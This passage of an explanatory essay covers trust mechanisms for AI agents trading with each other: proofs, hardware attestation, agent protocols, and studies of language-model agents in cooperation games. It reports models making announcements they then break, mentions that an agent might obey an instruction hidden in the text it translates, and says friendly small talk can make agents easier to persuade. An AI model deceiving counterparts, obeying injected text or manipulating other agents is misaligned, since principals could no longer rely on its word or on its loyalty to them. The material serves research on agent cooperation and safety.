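A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The protocol with the shuffled list needs one because B must know that A's encrypted list contains the three agreed pairs. A can make a second encrypted shuffle and let B toss a coin to decide whether A must show how it made the second list from the agreed pairs or how the second list matches the first.

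Neither answer alone reveals the order of the first list. But if that list is false, A can't answer both questions, so B catches A at least half the time. After 20 repetitions with fresh shuffles, a false list has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

Similar methods can prove that much longer calculations were done correctly. A seller could show that it has at least 20 in an account without revealing its balance, or that a particular language model produced a translation without revealing the model's weights. The buyer still has to trust the mathematical assumptions and check that the proven statement is the one it cares about. Proving which model produced a translation doesn't show that the translation is accurate, and a proof can't correct false input data.

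Attestation is signed evidence of which program is running, often produced by secure hardware. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program's code. The buyer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint. The buyer checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with that of the program the seller showed it. The random number prevents the seller from reusing an old signature.

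This raises *r*, the probability that the seller is running the program it showed. The buyer could also repeat the check before every job to find out whether a new program has taken over an old name. But the buyer must trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering, and Hu and Rong list weaknesses in both the hardware and its supply chain. A language model's fingerprint identifies the model but doesn't show how it will behave. Even an honest agent on a genuine chip might obey an instruction hidden in the text it is translating.

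| Evidence | What it shows about the seller's agent | What the buyer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a certain key sent the message | That nobody has stolen or sold the key |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation gave a stated result | The cryptography, the statement and the input data |
| Attestation | A certain program is on a genuine chip | The manufacturer, the chip and the program's behaviour |

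*Scaling Trust*, a research plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes secure hardware as practical today but less secure than advanced cryptography, which is still too slow for many uses. It therefore suggests hardware for deals with little at stake, and cryptography for valuable deals that need little computation or can tolerate the delay. In one hypothetical use, two agents negotiate by sharing private data through a chip that erases everything if they don't reach a deal.

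### Six kinds of trust in agent protocols

Hu and Rong compared the ways in which current protocols give agents a reason to trust each other, and distinguished six.

| Kind of trust | What an agent relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential that an issuer has signed | The issuer may be careless or slow to cancel it |
| Claim | The other agent's description of itself | Nobody has checked it |
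| Proof | A signature, zero-knowledge proof or attestation | It covers only what someone thought to specify |
| Stake | A deposit that a cheat forfeits | Someone must establish who cheated |
| Reputation | Past ratings | False reviews and new names |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what an agent can do | Tight limits make the agent less useful |

Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, A2A, relies mainly on claims and constraints. Each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities, and companies control which agents may connect. This works when the participants already know each other, but A2A has no shared reputation system, no stakes and no way to prove that an agent did its work correctly.

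The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, adds signed mandates that record what a person has authorised an agent to buy. If a buyer's agent orders a translation at a price of 2, the mandate can prove that its principal allowed the purchase. It can't show that the purchase was a good idea, and the agent may have misunderstood what the seller offered.

ERC-8004 covers the most kinds of trust mechanism because its registries can combine claims, credentials and ratings with proofs and stakes. Hu and Rong conclude that no single kind is enough. They recommend relying on claims and credentials for harmless tasks and adding small deposits for reversible payments. They would require proofs and larger stakes for actions with serious consequences, and would also require human approval for the most critical ones. They would use reputation to rank agents but never to waive a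 safety check.

Hu and Rong's advice to match precautions to the possible loss agrees with the earlier calculations, but they compared designs on paper and did not test how well the protocols withstand attacks. They call their approach "trustless-by-default", although proofs and stakes still depend on chip makers, validators or evaluators. Their advice relies most on ERC-8004's validation registry, the part that had no confirmed deployment in May.

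A constraint can limit a buyer's losses even if the buyer knows nothing about the seller. If the buyer caps its agent's spending at 2, it can't lose more than 2, however badly it has misjudged the seller.

### ARIA's programme and CCTI

ARIA wants AI agents to be able to negotiate securely and check each other's claims on people's behalf. Its programme for this, *Scaling Trust*, has a budget of nearly £50 million, according to the agency's page. The programme's research plan has three tracks: adversarial contests that test whether agents can coordinate safely, free tools that anyone can use, and basic research. According to the plan, agents can already help people with security decisions. The goal is agents that can choose suitable protocols for themselves and, eventually, invent new ones.

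In a short exploratory project between December 2025 and February 2026, Samuele Marro and his colleagues had language-model agents that didn't trust each other negotiate contracts and turn them into smart contracts. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview with Marro, reports that the agents could write useful agreements and enforce them with the smart contracts. It gives no success rates, so it's hard to tell how reliably they did this.

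Marro also says that such enforcement "cannot be undermined". That is too strong, because a clause requiring good German would still need an evaluator.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) is working on ways to prove claims about the world outside the ledger. It announced its launch on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. A supplier's agent says its company meets the specification, has low carbon emissions and is financially stable, but the records that would prove this are confidential. CCTI plans to use signatures to bind such records to their sources, and then to let the supplier prove facts about the records without showing them. It hypothesises that agents with these proofs will reach agreements that people, or agents without cryptography, could not.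 It has not yet published results.

CCTI's stated aim is to do this without trusted intermediaries. The proofs could show that the supplier calculated its emissions correctly from signed meter readings and hasn't altered them since. But if the supplier connected the meter to only half of the factory, every signature and proof would still be valid. The manufacturer therefore has to trust whoever installed or inspected the meter.

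## How language-model agents behave under these mechanisms

Game theory assumes that an agent knows its goals and can work out how to achieve them. A language model might instead cooperate out of habit, or try to maximise its payoff but misjudge how. To see how models behave, researchers have had them play these games against each other.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They gave each model a prompt listing the payoffs and told it to maximise its own total points. They called the actions A0 and A1 so that no model could react to words such as "cooperate". The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

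### Four games and four mechanisms

One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the translation game. In the public goods game, each of three players has 1 and can keep it or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, so contributing 1 returns only 0.5 of it to the contributor. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. Both earn the lower price, and the seller that chose it also takes 2 from the other, so they have reason to undercut each other until both charge 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, and the partner decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

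The models played each game once with no mechanism, and then under four mechanisms. Under repetition, they kept the same partner, had an 80 per cent chance of another round (δ = 0.8) and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they met a new partner each round and saw that partner's last three rounds. In a fuller version, they also saw the rounds of the partner's earlier partners, of those agents' partners, and so on. Under mediation, each model proposed a rule for a mediator, the models voted on the proposals, and each then chose whether to delegate its move to the winning mediator.

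Contracts worked in a similar way, except that the models proposed payments to each other that depended on their actions. Suppose a contract lets an agent that cooperates in the translation game collect 1.5 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 2. An agent that defects alone gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If both defect, each gets 1, but an agent that switched to cooperating would get 1.5. Cooperation is therefore better whatever the other agent does, as with a fine above 1.

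Tewolde and colleagues proved that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that δ is high enough in the case of repetition and reputation. A δ of 0.8 is high enough here. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gains 1 and then loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 if its partners punish it for the three rounds they can see. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the theory doesn't predict which of the two equilibria the models will reach.

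### What the models did

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not calculated |
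| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it usually kept its money in the public goods game. Earlier studies found that models trained to reason cooperate less, but here the models without reasoning defected too.

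These models were prompted to earn points, so defecting was the right answer. When a mechanism made cooperation profitable, they cooperated much more, and they mostly cited their own payoffs and equilibrium as reasons. With this prompt, they behaved much like strategic agents, and their cooperation under one mechanism is weak evidence of how they would behave without it.

However, the models did not behave very consistently as strategic agents. Under repetition, the lowest δ that can sustain full cooperation is 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma, 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and 0.625 in the trust game. Cooperation takes more patience when this threshold is higher, yet the models did best in the trust game and poorly in the traveler's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. Tewolde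 and colleagues suspect that models do well in the prisoner's dilemma because it is simple or because their training data contain so much about it.

Contracts and mediation leave agents less to work out, because the group needs only one good proposal, and once that proposal wins the vote, each agent faces a simple choice. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other agents did. Mediation did worse, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the better action but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable".

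A high average can hide an unequal split, because contracts move money between players. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if everyone defects, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets if everyone cooperates. Claude's average varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

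### Why reputation did so badly

Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what they change. A contract states the new payoffs, but an agent given a record of past rounds must interpret it and then guess how others will interpret its response. Uncertainty about the other players' intentions appeared in the models' reasoning for 58 per cent of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other mechanism.

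The models also had no agreed rule for judging a record. Each decided for itself whether a past defection was cheating or justified punishment, a condition under which most of the leading reputation rules collapsed in simulations. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. If they did this consistently, no agent would gain by building a good record. But partners have no record only in the first round, so the difference may just reflect a decline in cooperation as the game went on.

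A fifth game, the stag hunt, helps to separate these explanations. Its two players do best when both cooperate, and neither gains by cheating a partner that cooperates. The models earned 4.9 to 5.0 points out of a possible 5 with reputation, compared with 3.7 without a mechanism and 4.3 with contracts. So they could use reputation when nobody was tempted to cheat, but contracts seem to have confused the weaker models.

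The evidence that more information does harm is less clear. The fuller record lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23, but almost two thirds of that drop comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents did slightly better with the fuller record than with the simple one when records covered only two rounds (1.54 points against 1.49), and when δ was 0.9. Still, longer records tended to go with less cooperation under both versions. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which Tewolde and colleagues cite as a possible explanation, reports that agents become less inclined to cooperate when they can recall more of the past.

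A higher δ didn't help either, although in theory it should. With the simple record, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9. Under repetition, it stayed between 1.77 and 1.86 for every δ and record length tested. The models seem to respond to the prospect of meeting again, but hardly at all to how likely it is. The calculated limits for safe job sizes assume that the seller weighs the future correctly, so they may not protect a buyer when the seller is a language model.

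### What selection changes

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who switch to whichever models earn more. The six models start with equal shares of the population, and the shares of the more successful ones grow over 1,000 steps. The models themselves do not learn. With no mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the average falls to 0.02. Under repetition, the average rises to 0.99.

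Selection can favor either cooperators or defectors, because defectors always earn more in a single round but not always over a repeated game. In the translation game at δ = 0.8, grim trigger earns more than constant defection if over a quarter of the population plays it, and its advantage grows as the defectors disappear. The 0.99 therefore depends on the starting population having enough agents that cooperate with each other and stop cooperating with defectors. The simulation also adds no new agents, whereas a real market would keep receiving them, and some would be faulty or hostile.

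### The enforcer in the experiment

Contracts and mediation, which ranked highest before selection, both assume a trusted third party. The agents wrote the rules, but the experimenters' software carried them out. It made every payment the contract required and played every move the mediator's rules specified, and no agent could back out.

Repetition needs no enforcer, but it reached 0.59 in the mixed population and came close to full cooperation only after selection had removed the models that played the repeated game badly. Even then, the agents had help from an oracle, because the software showed each agent exactly what its partner had done.

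Reputation was tested under even more favorable conditions. Every record was true, every name was permanent and nobody could post a fake review, yet the average was at most 0.32. Sybils and dishonest reviewers can't explain that result, and adding them would be unlikely to improve it.

The ranking is uncertain because each combination of models played only three times, and the margins of error for repetition and mediation overlap. Developers have since replaced all six models. Tewolde stresses that the study compared particular versions of each mechanism, and that a reputation system with an agreed rule for judging records might do better. The games also had clear actions and known payoffs, which few real deals have.

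### One bad opening

In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament among six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, in which games ended at random. Mutual cooperation paid 2 a round and mutual defection 0, so any continuation probability δ above one third could sustain cooperation. The models averaged between 1.65 and 1.87 a round. Grim trigger, a strategy that takes a few lines of code, scored 1.81, and only Qwen3-max (1.87) and GPT-5-mini (1.84) beat it. Tit-for-tat scored 1.78.

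The sample matches that Yue and colleagues published show less consistent cooperation than averages this close to 2 suggest. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 played each other ten times at δ = 0.8. In five matches, neither ever defected. In the other five, DeepSeek defected in the first round, and the two models never cooperated in the same round. In one of these, DeepSeek cooperated in the second round while Gemini retaliated, and both defected from then on. In another, DeepSeek cooperated every other round, but Gemini never cooperated in return. A single error sets off the same kind of feud between unforgiving strategies, but here the error was DeepSeek's own opening move.

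Older models could be just as unforgiving. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after its partner defected once. It also did badly in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. GPT-4 failed to take turns, which is the obvious solution. Its behaviour changed when the researchers gave it more information about the other player or asked it to predict the other's move before choosing. *CoopEval* cites another study that found early models more forgiving than people, so not all language models are unforgiving.

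### Announcements that don't match actions

Agents in a market can also tell each other what they intend to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six games of ten rounds each in groups of five. In every round, an agent first wrote a private plan, then made a non-binding public announcement, and finally acted.

How often a model broke its word depended mostly on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 97 per cent of the time in the diner's dilemma, where the bill is split equally and each diner therefore gains by ordering the expensive meal. In the weakest-link game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, GPT-5.2 broke its word 15 per cent of the time and Claude never did. This is roughly how a strategic agent would behave, because it has reason to make the other diners believe it will order the cheap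 meal whatever it plans, but in the weakest-link game it usually gains when the others know what it will do.

Agents can also break their word in ways that help the group, though. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama agents broke their word 98 per cent of the time by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, just short of the 3 that full cooperation would have earned them, while the GPT-5.2 groups ordered the expensive meal and earned 2. An observer who counted only broken promises would rate both models' agents as equally untrustworthy.

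In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, more than 90 per cent of the breaks already appeared in the agent's private plan. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model decides. The prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

Groups that mixed models fared worse. When one Llama agent played the diner's dilemma with four Claude agents, its average payoff was 0.02 and theirs was 2.62. Llama seems to have treated announcements as commitments, so when the Claude agents announced the cheap meal, it ordered that meal but they did not. Llama's payoff was slightly lower when it announced last, even though it had heard everyone else's announcements. The gap between Llama and Claude appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, even though the agents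 saw the true results each time. The gaps were much smaller in the other games.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both began by announcing the cheap meal and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive meal. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although every agent was still defecting and earning 2. The ratings measured whether the others kept their word, so a buyer that wanted to know whether a seller would cooperate could easily misread them.

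### Playing against a copy

Programs that cooperate with their own copies are the oldest example of program equilibrium, and two agents built on the same model are nearly copies. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models treat such near-copies differently from other agents. Four models played a 20-round public goods game in which each player received 10 points a round and chose how many to contribute. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or as the same model.

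In the first experiment, telling models that they were playing a copy of themselves changed their contributions by up to 4 points a round. Three of the four models contributed less if they had also been told to value the common good, and more if they had been told to be selfish. In the second, which reworded the prompts and didn't ask for reasoning, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly contributed less. The opponent in both experiments was really a different model. When four real copies of Sonnet 4 played together with instructions to value the common good, knowing that they were copies raised their contributions by up to 2.5 points. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant, and their direction changed with the wording and set-up, so a principal can't count on identical agents to cooperate.

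A numerical similarity score has a more regular effect. Suppose an agent believes its partner will make the same choice with probability *s*, and treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's. In the translation game, it expects 2*s* from cooperating and *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s* from defecting, so it cooperates if *s* is at least 0.75. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma with a reported similarity score. The effect varied greatly between models, but some switched to full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 per cent. With more than two players, this kind of cooperation became very difficult.

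Tewolde, who worked on the study, reports that the models cooperated about as much when the similarity score was arbitrary as when it came from a meaningful comparison of strategies. The models also tended to overestimate their similarity to other models. A dishonest seller could therefore gain a buyer's cooperation by claiming a high score, unless someone the buyer trusts measures it.

### Asking a model whether it trusts

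In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues compared how much models said they trusted a partner with how they behaved towards it. They tried 24 ways of building trust between two copies of a model, such as a few turns of small talk, a scripted friendly conversation, or a system prompt describing a long collaboration. They gave the trusting model a psychological questionnaire about its partner, offered it investments of up to $100,000 that the partner might not repay, and tested how easily the partner could persuade it.

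The methods that most raised agents' stated trust in their partners often did not raise investment. Across the 24 methods, the correlation between stated trust and the share invested was −0.12 when the budget was $10, −0.54 at $1,000 and −0.06 at $100,000. The questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to what the agents will risk, although these figures compare methods averaged over three models and don't show that an individual agent that states more trust invests less.

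More worryingly, friendly small talk made the models easier to persuade. When given the same argument against their original answer to a disputed question, they were about 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to change it if they had first chatted with their partner about unrelated subjects. The chat contained no evidence that the partner was reliable, so a seller's agent could use small talk on a buyer's agent at almost no expense.

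Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 in single conversations, and newer models may be harder to win over. But their results suggest that trust is better measured by what an agent does, as Chen did by counting checks.
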